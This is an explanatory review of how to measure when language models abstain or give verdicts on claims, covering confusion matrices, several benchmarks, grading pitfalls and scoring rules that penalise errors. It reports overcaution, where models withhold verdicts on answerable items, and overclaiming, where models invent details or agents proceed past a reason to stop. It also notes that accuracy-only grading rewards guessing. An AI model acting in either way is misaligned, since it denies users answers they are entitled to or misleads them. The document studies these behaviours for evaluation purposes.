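Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, had two annotators check scientific claims paired with passages that looked relevant but were not supposed to settle them. In a batch of 250 pairs, 10.8% were unsuitable, for instance because the passage did settle the claim or the case was ambiguous. The annotators agreed 94.8% of the time on whether a pair was a valid example of insufficient evidence (kappa 0.74), but only 54.9% of the time on the type of insufficiency, such as whether a passage was merely on the same broad topic or supplied part of the proof (kappa 0.36). These types are all shortcomings of the evidence, so the result doesn't directly concern missing context or knowledge gaps, but it suggests that reference labels for why a claim can't be judged will be noisier than labels for "cannot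 judge".

Published agreement figures can also make the task look easier than it is. AVeriTeC's annotators reached a kappa of 0.62 on its four labels, or 0.50 by a stricter formula. But Schlichtkrull and colleagues had already discarded every claim whose verdicts still differed after two rounds of annotation, probably including many borderline cases.

Language models now do some of this labelling, and they need the same warning that FEVER's annotators received. *LLMpedia* (2026) writes out a model's knowledge as an encyclopedia, then uses a model to check the resulting claims against evidence. The checking prompt strictly requires the label "insufficient", never "refuted", for any claim the evidence does not mention. Without this rule, a naive judge treats unmentioned claims as contradicted, which inflates the measured rate of false claims and confuses knowledge gaps with factual errors.

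### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

When "cannot judge" is one of the labels, a model can overclaim by giving a verdict on an item that cannot be judged, or overabstain by answering "cannot judge" on an item that can be judged. A confusion matrix shows both errors by counting the answers separately for each reference label. The one below is for two invented models on 300 statements.

| Reference label | Model A: "true" | Model A: "false" | Model A: "cannot judge" | Model B: "true" | Model B: "false" | Model B: "cannot judge" |
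|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 95 | 5 | 0 | 70 | 5 | 25 |
| False | 5 | 95 | 0 | 5 | 70 | 25 |
| Cannot judge | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Both models get 240 of 300 statements right, an accuracy of 80%, and both confuse true with false 10 times. Model A's other 50 errors are all overclaims, and Model B's are all overabstentions. Macro F1 barely separates the models, at 78.5 for A and 80.0 for B. Two simple rates separate them clearly: the share of statements that cannot be judged but get a verdict (50% for A, 0% for B), and the share that can be judged but get none (0% for A, 25% for B).

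The tie also depends on the mix of items. In AVeriTeC's development set, 7.0% of claims have the label "not enough evidence". If the same share of statements here were "cannot judge" and each model behaved as before, A would be about 92% accurate and B about 72%. Models that overclaim therefore score better on tests with few such items.

This makes overall accuracy on AVeriTeC hard to interpret. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists the accuracy of several systems on the development set, and the best reached 75.2%. Always answering "refuted" would score 61.0%, and a system that never answered "not enough evidence" would lose at most 7 points of accuracy. Scores for each label are more informative. In 2023, Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 71 on "refuted" but only 20 on "not enough evidence" and 2 on "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

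Even the full matrix does not show whether Model B withheld those 50 verdicts because of knowledge gaps or out of too much caution.

### Which way real models err

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) found both patterns in small open models. It used 2,035 scientific and clinical claims, of which 1,010 were supported or contradicted by a source text and 1,025 were labeled "not enough evidence". Each model saw the five most relevant sentences from the source and had to ignore outside knowledge. The accuracies in the table are from the paper, and the other figures come from its counts and rates, some of which are rounded.

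| Model | Accuracy | Overabstentions (of 1,010) | Overclaims (of 1,025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 80.8% | about 320 | about 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 267 | about 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2% | about 160 | about 205 |

Qwen3 and Mistral are less than 4 points apart in accuracy, but Qwen3 overclaims about a fifth as often as Mistral and overabstains twice as often. Some of the overabstentions may have been right given what the model saw, because the search sometimes missed the evidence. In a tuning set, it missed all the relevant sentences for 6% of claims. The "not enough evidence" claims all came from one source dataset and the contradicted claims from another, so the models may have reacted partly to differences in style.

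The researchers tried to prevent unsupported verdicts by accepting a model's answer only if a smaller classifier agreed, and otherwise recording "not enough evidence". For Qwen3, this corrected 11 wrong answers and overturned 133 right ones. This was predictable from its confusion matrix, since Qwen3 rarely overclaimed. Even for Mistral, which overclaimed far more, the rule corrected 77 answers and overturned 178 right ones.

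In other tests, *InteGround* (2025) found that language models often overclaimed by treating incomplete evidence as if it proved the claim, apparently because they filled the gaps from their own knowledge. Adding a classifier's predictions to the prompt helped them notice incomplete evidence, but made them less accurate when the evidence was sufficient.

The results also depend on how researchers create the items with insufficient evidence. Qiu and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on claims with a placeholder, such as an empty field, in place of evidence. The model learned to spot these placeholders instead of weighing evidence, so it recognised them perfectly but never answered "not enough information" on 54 human-checked items whose passages were related to the claim but did not settle it.

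Without extra training, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 96.3% of those 54 items. Part of that success came from overabstaining, because it answered "not enough information" on 45.3% of the main test, where only 34.5% of items had that label. After training on a mixture of constructions, it recognised fewer of the 54 items, 85.6% on average, but used the label 34.3% of the time on the main test. Its F1 on refuted claims rose from 53.2 to 79.5. Counting only the insufficient items each version caught would have made the untrained one look better. All these models are far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, so the figures are better evidence about how to measure the problem than about how often it occurs in current models.

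## Letting the model decline to judge, and recognising when it has

Whether a model overclaims or overabstains depends partly on whether its instructions let it decline to judge. On LIAR-New, Pelrine and colleagues used a prompt that let GPT-4 decline by answering 0.5. The prompt also told GPT-4 not to make assumptions, so the results reflect both that instruction and the extra answer.

### What GPT-4 did with 0.5

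GPT-4 answered 0.5 for 906 (47%) of the 1,930 statements in the experiment. The table compares its accuracy on the rest with its accuracy on all statements under the forced prompt. Two of the shares are ranges because the paper doesn't show how many of the 27 excluded statements were Hard and how many were Impossible.

| Label | Answered 0.5 | Share of that label | Accuracy on the rest | Accuracy when forced |
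|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 248 | 27% | 94.4% | 91.0% |
| Hard | 352 | 61–62% | 86.5% | 74.0% |
| Impossible | 306 | 68–70% | 91.4% | 71.0% |
| All | 906 | 47% | 92.3% | 81.2% |

A model that withheld 47% of its verdicts at random would have withheld about 47% under each label. GPT-4 clearly did better, withholding a verdict on just over two thirds of the Impossible statements. But it also withheld a verdict on 27% of the Possible statements. If the Hard statements also count as judgeable, it withheld a verdict on about 40% of all judgeable statements. Only 34% of its abstentions were on Impossible statements.

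Allowing GPT-4 to answer 0.5 also reduced the number of statements it judged correctly. The accuracies imply about 1,567 right answers and 363 wrong ones under the forced prompt, and about 945 right and 79 wrong with 0.5 available. GPT-4 therefore lost more than two right answers for each error it avoided. Pelrine and colleagues consider this trade-off reasonable, since a wrong verdict on misinformation can do much more harm than no verdict. The loss is also smaller than it looks, because about 190 of the 622 lost right answers were on Impossible statements, where a match with PolitiFact depended on luck or on an assumption about the context.

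GPT-4 still gave a verdict on about 140 Impossible statements, and 91.4% of those verdicts matched the reference label. It may have guessed the context correctly, as it did with the abortion figures, or the annotators may have been too strict about some statements. The high share of false statements also raised the match rate. An evaluator who looked only at selective accuracy would see no sign that these verdicts were overclaims.

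Since 0.5 covers both reasons for declining, the counts don't show which one applied. GPT-4 could have abstained on many of the 248 Possible statements because it lacked information about events after its training. The Possibility labels describe the statement, not GPT-4's reason for abstaining. GPT-4 may have answered 0.5 to an Impossible statement because it lacked information about the event, not because the speaker's name was missing.

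On the older LIAR dataset, the same prompt led GPT-4 to withhold a verdict on 914 statements, roughly three quarters of the total, compared with only 69 refusals when it was asked for a score from 0 to 100. Its accuracy on the statements it did judge was 82.2%, about 14 points above the best result without the option to abstain. True and false statements are fairly balanced in LIAR, so a habit of answering "false" can't explain the gain. But nobody has labelled LIAR for missing context, so it's unclear how many of the 914 abstentions were justified.

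The exact counts may not hold even for other versions of GPT-4. Most of the experiments used the March 2023 version, which was 66.5% accurate on LIAR with the forced prompt, while the June version was only 56.0% accurate.

### Twenty datasets of questions that call for abstention

LIAR-New covers one kind of text and mainly one model. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix ordinary questions with more than 35,000 that a model shouldn't answer directly. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The paper groups the questions into six scenarios, which only partly match the distinction between missing context and knowledge gaps.

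| Scenario | What is wrong with the question | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified context | The accompanying text lacks key details, such as the quantities in a maths problem | Missing context |
| Underspecified intent | The question itself leaves something out, such as which country it concerns | Missing context |
| Stale | The answer changed after the models' training | Knowledge gap |
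| Answer unknown | Nobody has established the answer | Neither, since there is no fact to look up |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Neither, since the model can correct the assumption |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views | Neither |

For several datasets, the researchers took maths and science problems that begin with a description and end with a question, then deleted the description. This gives pairs of questions that differ only in whether the context is there.

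As in Wen and colleagues' grid, each question has a fixed label for whether a model should abstain, so the label can't reflect what a particular model knows. Kirichenko and colleagues focused on recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained, because the models rarely abstained on questions they should have answered.

Recall varied from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on medical questions from which the researchers had removed patient details. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall, while GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest. These models are now old, but the result shows that a model can get better at answering without getting better at declining.

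In the Tülu 3 series, whose developers published the model after each training stage, training on example conversations and on human preferences improved recall in most scenarios. Recall on underspecified context got worse, perhaps because the examples included few such questions. The final stage, which rewarded the model for answers that a program could check, then lowered recall.

That fits the results for reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were trained from, and found that the reasoning models were 24% worse at abstaining on average. They were worse even on maths and science, which reasoning training emphasises. When the researchers let one of the models reason for longer, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its recall stayed flat on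 one set of underspecified maths problems and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

Both kinds of model did better with a system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's question) that described when not to answer. Recall rose with little loss of precision. The researchers doubt that this fixes the models' underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. But a prompt can't teach a model to spot a missing quantity, so at least some of the low recall came from models that could notice a problem but didn't treat it as a reason to decline.

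### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

Liu, Liu and colleagues tested that possibility in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025). They gave five open reasoning models 1,000 maths problems that had been made unsolvable, for instance by deleting a condition. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" and give a reason if a problem lacked information or couldn't be solved.

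In some responses, the model correctly abstained. Others were answers based on invented details, such as a $9.99 handling charge. In the rest, the model repeated the same reasoning until it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens (word fragments). One such problem used an operation, "⊗", without defining it, and the model kept returning to the missing definition without drawing a conclusion.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the models had recognised the flaw by interrupting their reasoning at many points and asking for an immediate answer. The model correctly abstained at one of these points in more than half of the cases where the reasoning had gone in circles, and in a notable share of those that had ended with an invented detail. At the same points, the models could often explain what was wrong with the problem.

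The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate solvable problems from unsolvable ones. By the end of the model's reasoning, most probes were over 80% accurate.

"Knowingly" is a strong word for this evidence. A model that gets many chances to stop has many chances to reply "I don't know", and the request for an explanation revealed that the problem was unanswerable. The probes avoid both difficulties, but they may have learned to recognise traces of the editing that made the problems unsolvable. Kirichenko and colleagues found another reason for caution. When they counted doubts expressed during the reasoning as abstentions, recall rose but precision fell, especially for a model trained to write "Wait" and check itself, so such doubts are common on solvable problems too.

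The models' confidence suggests a more modest explanation, that they may have detected a problem too weakly for it to change the answer. When interrupted, they assigned lower probability to "I don't know" in the cases where they went on to fail than in those where they abstained. Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. A method that monitored the activations and prompted the model to abstain raised abstention on a test sample from 17–54% to 61–78%.

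Their larger models abstained more often, which seems to contradict the finding that size makes little difference. But they tested only maths problems, told every model it could decline, and compared different model families as well as sizes. AbstentionBench averages over many subjects, but on its underspecified maths problems, more accurate models also tended to abstain more.

A later comparison by Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, covers more model families and includes people. It tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The gap between answering well and abstaining well was larger in the reasoning versions than in the ordinary versions of the same models. The reasoning models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information, and the rest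 was often redundant.

All the reasoning models also abstained less reliably than the 83 people whose answers the researchers analysed, but the two groups had different tasks. People saw examples of both kinds of question and then chose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable". The models answered in free text without being offered that choice, although their prompt warned that information might be missing. Asking the models the same two-way question would show how much of the difference comes from the format.

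Stronger models can also carry on after encountering a reason to stop. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 15 models as agents, which act through software instead of only replying. In its tasks, the reason to stop emerged during the work. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped correctly in 79.4% of runs and Kimi K2.5 in 48.5%. For every model, the most common failure was to encounter the reason and proceed anyway, which happened in 17.5% to 34.0% of runs. An agent may have read the relevant text without grasping its importance, so these failures don't prove that it knew it should stop.

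### How 2026 models use the option

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on two versions of 194 questions from Arctic research. One version offered the right answer, three wrong answers and "I abstain from answering". The other replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one. The first two columns of figures are from the paper, and the last is an approximation calculated from its published rates.

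| Model | Abstained, right answer offered | Abstained, right answer removed | Accuracy when it answered, right answer offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |
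| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1. The models differed far more in how often they abstained overall.

Wilcox and colleagues call every abstention in the first version false, because a right answer was available. That label suits a test of whether a model can detect when the right answer is missing, but many of these abstentions were probably justified because the model lacked the knowledge to answer. Astra declined 63% of the questions and got about 92% of the rest right. Sol answered almost every question and got about 40% wrong. Sonnet 5 abstained nearly half the time but wasn't noticeably more accurate than the Gemini models, so its abstentions were much less selective than Astra's.

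A knowledge gap also limits how much a model can react when the right answer is removed, since it has to know the answer to notice that it is missing. Astra chose the right answer in about 34% of its responses to the first version. If it had abstained in all of those cases once the right answer was removed, its abstention rate would have risen by about 34 points instead of 11. Sol chose the right answer about 57% of the time, and its abstention rate rose by 2 points. Some of those right choices were guesses or came from eliminating the other options, but both models evidently often chose a wrong option when the right one was gone. The questions passed automated checks but were not reviewed by Arctic experts, so a few of the reference answers may be wrong.

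This design tests missing options rather than missing context. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) comes closer to the senator problem. It uses 6,069 pairs, each with an image and an instruction for a robot. Across six leading models, the abstention rate was 41.3% when an instruction referred to something that wasn't there, but only 2.6% when it could refer to more than one thing. A model that sees two cups and is told to pick up "the cup" can always pick one, just as a model can always assume that "the senator" is a particular person. Within the GPT 5.4 family, size again had little effect, and more reasoning reduced abstention.

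On questions that combine text and images, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that no set-up with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or an open Qwen model closed half the gap to human experts. However, the expert level was estimated from other scores rather than measured on these questions. Training a model to abstain doesn't necessarily help it choose when to abstain. *DeclineCraft* (2026) found that two models trained this way attempted only about 43% of answerable questions.

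### A firm tone is not a verdict

An abstention is easy to count when the model has a fixed option for it, such as 0.5, but in free text someone has to decide whether the model has given a verdict. Tone is a poor guide, because "There is definitely not enough information to judge this claim" is firm but gives no verdict.

Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues ran into this problem in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), when they compared how certain GPT-4 was about LIAR statements with how assertively it explained its verdicts. One statement was that insured people in Florida pay about $2,000 per hospital stay to cover the uninsured. The explanation gave four reasons why the figure was hard to determine, called the claim difficult to assess without data, and ended by calling the dollar amount an oversimplification. It scored 0.68 for assertiveness on a scale from 0 to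 1. A reader could take the explanation as a mild "false" or as an abstention, and the score doesn't show which reading is right.

To separate the cases, the researchers had GPT-4 read each explanation and return 1 if it said the statement was true or probably true, −1 if false or probably false, and 0 if neither. People labelled 100 explanations the same way, marking an explanation "neither" if it said too much context was missing. The sample contained extra cases with certainty scores near the middle, where abstentions were most likely. People and GPT-4 agreed on 86.7% of the labels (Cohen's kappa 0.75).

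Those two figures imply that chance agreement would be about 47%, so the reading is clearly informative. The overall figures don't show how often the two agreed on "neither", the label that matters most for detecting abstentions. Ghafouri and colleagues found that GPT-4's explanations were still too assertive after they allowed for firm statements of uncertainty, so those statements don't explain their main result. The researchers suggest adding an "unverified" class to "true" and "false".

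This three-way reading scores the explanation's conclusion, so it handles hedged verdicts sensibly. "Probably false" becomes −1, and "I can't tell without a date" becomes 0. But a 0 can still mean that the date was missing, that the model didn't know the city, or that the explanation was too muddled to have a conclusion.

### Counting a missing answer as an abstention

Simpler detectors look for fixed phrases. The evaluation in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) starts by searching for abstention phrases only inside the box where the model puts its final answer, so a passing "I don't know" in the reasoning isn't counted. The researchers ran one test with a prompt that suggested "I don't know" and "False premise" as possible answers, and another with no such hint. Reporting both results helps to distinguish abstentions the model makes on its own from those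 the prompt encourages.

A detector can also count a formatting failure as an abstention. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether models refrained from calling a software function when no available function fitted the request. One reasoning model wrote its function calls in a format that the scoring program couldn't read. The program treated those calls as invalid and counted missing calls as correct abstentions, which gave the model an abstention score of 0.975. Its accuracy on requests that did need a function was only 0.105. The researchers recognised the scores as artefacts and left the model out of the comparison.

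The same mistake can happen in a truthfulness test if a program counts every reply without a readable verdict as an abstention. Pelrine and colleagues avoided it on LIAR because someone read all 69 replies that lacked a usable number. The circling responses in Liu and colleagues' study also need their own category, because a model that runs out of tokens has given neither a verdict nor an abstention, even if it ended by writing that a condition seemed to be missing.

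### The same reply under different grading rules

Even when a grader reads a reply correctly, tests differ in what they count as declining. TruthfulQA, a 2021 test by Lin, Hilton and Evans, uses questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. It counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" is fully truthful. A model that always replied that way would score poorly on a separate measure of informativeness. Because a confident error lowers the truthfulness score and an abstention lowers the informativeness score, evaluators can distinguish the two as long as they report both scores.

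SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024, grades each answer as "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". An answer is "not attempted" if it leaves out the reference answer without contradicting it. The grading instructions give the example of a question about the names of Obama's children. Both "I don't know" and a request to clarify which Obama the user means count as "not attempted", so the grade doesn't distinguish missing knowledge from missing context.

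Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention more broadly, to include expressing uncertainty, adding caveats and answering only part of a question. If a model is asked where Bissau is and replies "Possibly Congo, but I'm not sure", the reply could count as an abstention on AbstentionBench, but it would be graded incorrect on SimpleQA, where a wrong answer is incorrect even if the model hedges. A model could therefore have a higher abstention rate on one test than on the other without behaving any differently.

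A grader's catch-all label can add to the confusion. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained models to treat a false statement in the prompt as true. Another language model graded each reply by comparing it with descriptions of two worlds, one in which the false statement was true and one in which it wasn't. The grader could choose either world or "ambiguous". The definition of "ambiguous", taken from an earlier study, includes replies that are vague, fit both worlds, contradict key facts or contain invented details that match neither world.

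One of their false facts is that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. Three imaginary replies show what the label can combine:

- "I'm not certain who founded Apple" is an abstention.
- "Bill Gates founded Apple in California in 1976" mixes the false account with the true one.
- "Two engineers in Denver founded Apple in 1983" is a confident error that matches neither account.

This does little harm in Sutradhar and Roger's study, which measures how often models act on the false fact. In a truthfulness evaluation, treating "ambiguous" as "declined" would count the third reply, a confident error, as a sensible abstention. Separate labels for "no verdict", "contradictory" and "matches neither" would prevent that.

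### When the judge lacks context

A judge can lack information too, like the model it grades. Suppose a model replies to the claim about the senator with "Senator Lee said this in a 2019 speech, so the statement is true." A judge that sees only the claim and the reply can tell that the model gave a verdict, but not whether it identified the right speaker or invented one. If the judge can only grade the reply "correct" or "incorrect", it has to guess, just as a model does when it isn't allowed to decline.

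Evaluators can avoid much of this by giving the judge the information it needs. Sutradhar and Roger give their judge both accounts, so it doesn't need background knowledge about who founded Apple. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write an explanation of the flaw in each unsolvable problem, as a reference for grading models' stated reasons. The best of their models, Qwen3-14B, abstained on 54.2% of unsolvable problems in one test but gave a correct reason on only 48.2%. About one in nine of its abstentions therefore had a wrong explanation, which counting "I don't know" answers would have missed.

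Recognising an abstention takes less information than grading an answer, but judges still make mistakes. AbstentionBench uses a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to read each question and reply and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the model abstained. The judge's verdicts matched human labels 88% of the time. If it erred equally often in both directions, it would shrink every difference in measured abstention rates between models by about a quarter, so a true gap of 20 points would appear as about 15. Errors that depend on writing style would be worse, because they could create a gap where none exists. The human check used replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model, so it doesn't show how accurately the judge classifies replies from the reasoning models in the comparison.

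A judge also needs a label for declining to grade, such as "cannot grade", that is separate from the labels for the reply. If it has only a catch-all such as "ambiguous", it may give a clear reply it can't follow the same label as a vague one. If 10% of replies are mislabelled this way and the evaluator counts them as abstentions, the model's measured coverage falls by 10 points even though it answered every time. A person can read the replies marked "cannot grade", supply the missing date or speaker, and have the judge grade them again.

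## Scoring rules that decide when abstaining beats guessing

Once a grader can separate right verdicts, wrong verdicts and abstentions, the evaluator must decide how many points each one earns. That decision can reverse the ranking of two models, and it sets the confidence level above which answering earns more points on average than abstaining.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong verdict loses L points, where L is the error penalty. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

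p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above 0, so when p(1 + L) > L. Dividing by 1 + L gives the threshold:

answer only if p > t, where t = L / (1 + L)

With no penalty L for a wrong answer, the threshold t is 0 and any chance of being right justifies an answer. The threshold rises to 0.5 when L is 1, 0.75 when L is 3 and 0.9 when L is 9. A model that is 80% likely to be right can expect 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points when L is 3, but 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 point when L is 9, so it should answer in the first case and abstain in the second.

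Researchers usually credit this rule to C. K. Chow. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) deals with pattern-recognition systems that may reject an input instead of assigning it to a class. Under Chow's rule, the system picks the most probable class but rejects the input if that class's probability is below a cut-off. The cut-off depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection, not on the number of classes.

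How large the penalty L must be to make abstaining worthwhile depends on the number of classes. With K classes, the most probable one always has a probability of at least 1/K, so abstaining can score better than guessing only if t is above 1/K, which means L > 1/(K − 1). On a true-or-false test, a penalty of 1 or less therefore never gives a model a reason to abstain. United Nations University's *Why AI keeps making up facts* mentions that older versions of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, penalised wrong answers. The deduction was a quarter of a point on questions with five options, exactly 1/(K − 1), so blind guessing neither gained nor lost points on average.

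An uneven mix of labels further raises the value of L needed for abstaining to beat guessing. About 85% of LIAR-New's statements are on the false side, so a model with no other information can answer "false" every time and be right with probability p = 0.85. Abstaining scores better than this only when L is above 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7.

The next table applies Chow's rule to three classes, "true", "false" and "cannot judge", with invented probabilities for two familiar statements.

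| Statement | True | False | Cannot judge | Best reply, L = 1 | Best reply, L = 3 | Best reply, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The city of Bissau is in Congo" | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | "False" (expects 0.10) | Abstain ("false" expects −0.80) | Abstain ("false" expects −3.50) |
| "The senator said the earth is flat" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | "Cannot judge" (expects 0.70) | "Cannot judge" (expects 0.40) | Abstain ("cannot judge" expects −0.50) |

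"Cannot judge" is one of the three labels here, so it can be wrong like the other two. Abstaining expresses uncertainty about which label applies. A model that is unsure about Bissau should abstain once the penalty reaches 3. A model that has detected the missing name should still answer "cannot judge" at that penalty.

### Why the usual grading rewards guessing

Most tests set L to 0, often without anyone describing it as a choice. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) proves that under such binary grading a model never maximises its expected score by abstaining. Abstaining always earns 0, while at least one of the possible answers has some chance of being right, and even a 1% chance is worth an expected 0.01 points. The proof holds whatever the model believes about the question.

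Their comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, shows how penalizing wrong answers can change a ranking. The older o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the other 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses L points, o4-mini scores 20.6 − 76.8L and GPT-5-mini scores 16.0 − 20.8L, so GPT-5-mini ranks higher when L exceeds 4.6/56.0, or about 0.08.

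Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards. Nine gave practically no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some factual errors gets a 5 or 6, so a partly invented reply may still outscore an honest refusal. Less prominent tests sometimes reward declining. In one example from the Bias Benchmark for QA, two people flee the scene of a bombing, and the model has to say which one planted the bomb. The text doesn't give enough information to tell, and the benchmark has an answer category for this, which it marks as correct.

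Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten benchmarks, asks expert-level questions and reports calibration error alongside accuracy. This doesn't fill the gap because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

Better models will make fewer errors, but they will still have an incentive to guess when they are unsure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions are unanswerable regardless of a model's size or search tools.

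The *Nature* paper has a theory of where the errors come from in the first place. Pretraining, the first stage of training, fits a model to a large body of text. Producing only valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from invalid, and the paper derives a lower bound of roughly

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying

Birthdays follow no pattern, so no classifier could pick out the right date for one that appears nowhere in the training data. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach a model to abstain on such facts, but abstaining lowers its score when developers choose between versions by accuracy.

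### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" questions, which include the scoring rule for errors and abstentions. The rule can deduct L points for an error or give partial credit of t for abstaining. These two forms are equivalent. With t = 0.75, for example, a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0.75 and an error 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, which is the rule for L = 3.

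They tested the idea on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions in February 2026 with four models that were then at or near the frontier. They also tried to reduce errors with a simple consistency check, in which the model answers twice, then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it replies "I don't know". Each cell in the table shows the average score per question without the check, then with it.

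| Model | Rubric not stated, L = 0 | Rubric not stated, L = 1 | Rubric stated, L = 0 | Rubric stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

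The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which fell for every model with the check, so a developer who looked only at that column would reject the check. But the first two columns together imply that the check reduced Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% of questions to 9%, and its right answers from 71% to 61%. The model lost about one right answer for every two errors avoided, so the check improves its score if the penalty for a wrong answer is above roughly 0.5. The break-even penalty is lower for the other three models.

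With the rubric stated, the check improved the score at every penalty, including 0. At penalty 0, however, the instructions told the model always to answer, so after a disagreement it picked the better of its two answers instead of declining. The second column also shows that a penalty of 1 would have favoured the check even if the models had not known about it. Stating the penalty lets the models adjust to it. Without the check, telling the models about the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

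The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. A score is negative exactly when selective accuracy is below t. At L = 9, the models were told to answer only if they were more than 90% likely to be right, but fewer than 90% of their answers were right. A positive score doesn't show that a model abstained whenever it should have, because enough near-certain answers can offset many that had less than a t chance of being right.

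Open rubrics also allow a cleaner test of forced answers than GLOBAL-LIAR, which scored forced and unforced verdicts on different statements. When the instructions gave no credit for abstaining, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything. It got 21.8% right, now ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, and 76.7% wrong. Its share of right answers rose 5.8 points from its first run, while its share of wrong answers rose 55.9 points. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so in the first run GPT-5-mini had mostly declined questions it couldn't answer.

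Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold, so a test without one is closer to normal use. A hidden rubric with penalties suited to each question could also test whether a model can estimate how serious an error would be. The three outcomes do not include a hedged answer such as "I would guess that...", which gives a verdict while warning that it may be wrong.

### The price of GPT-4's abstentions on LIAR-New

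The same arithmetic applies to the experiment in which Pelrine and colleagues let GPT-4 answer 0.5. When it had to choose, GPT-4 gave about 1,567 right verdicts and 363 wrong ones. With the option, it withheld 906 verdicts and gave about 945 right ones and 79 wrong ones. Its total scores are

forced: 1,567 − 363L

with the 0.5 option: 945 − 79L

Guessing and declining score equally when 622 = 284L, which gives an L of about 2.19. The matching threshold is 2.19/3.19, or about 0.69. Declining is better than guessing only if a wrong verdict does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a right one does good.

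| Penalty | GPT-4, forced | GPT-4 with 0.5 | Always "false" (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0 | 1,567 | 945 | 1,650 |
| L = 1 | 1,204 | 866 | 1,370 |
| L = 2 | 841 | 787 | 1,090 |
| L = 3 | 478 | 708 | 810 |
| L = 9 | −1,700 | 234 | −870 |

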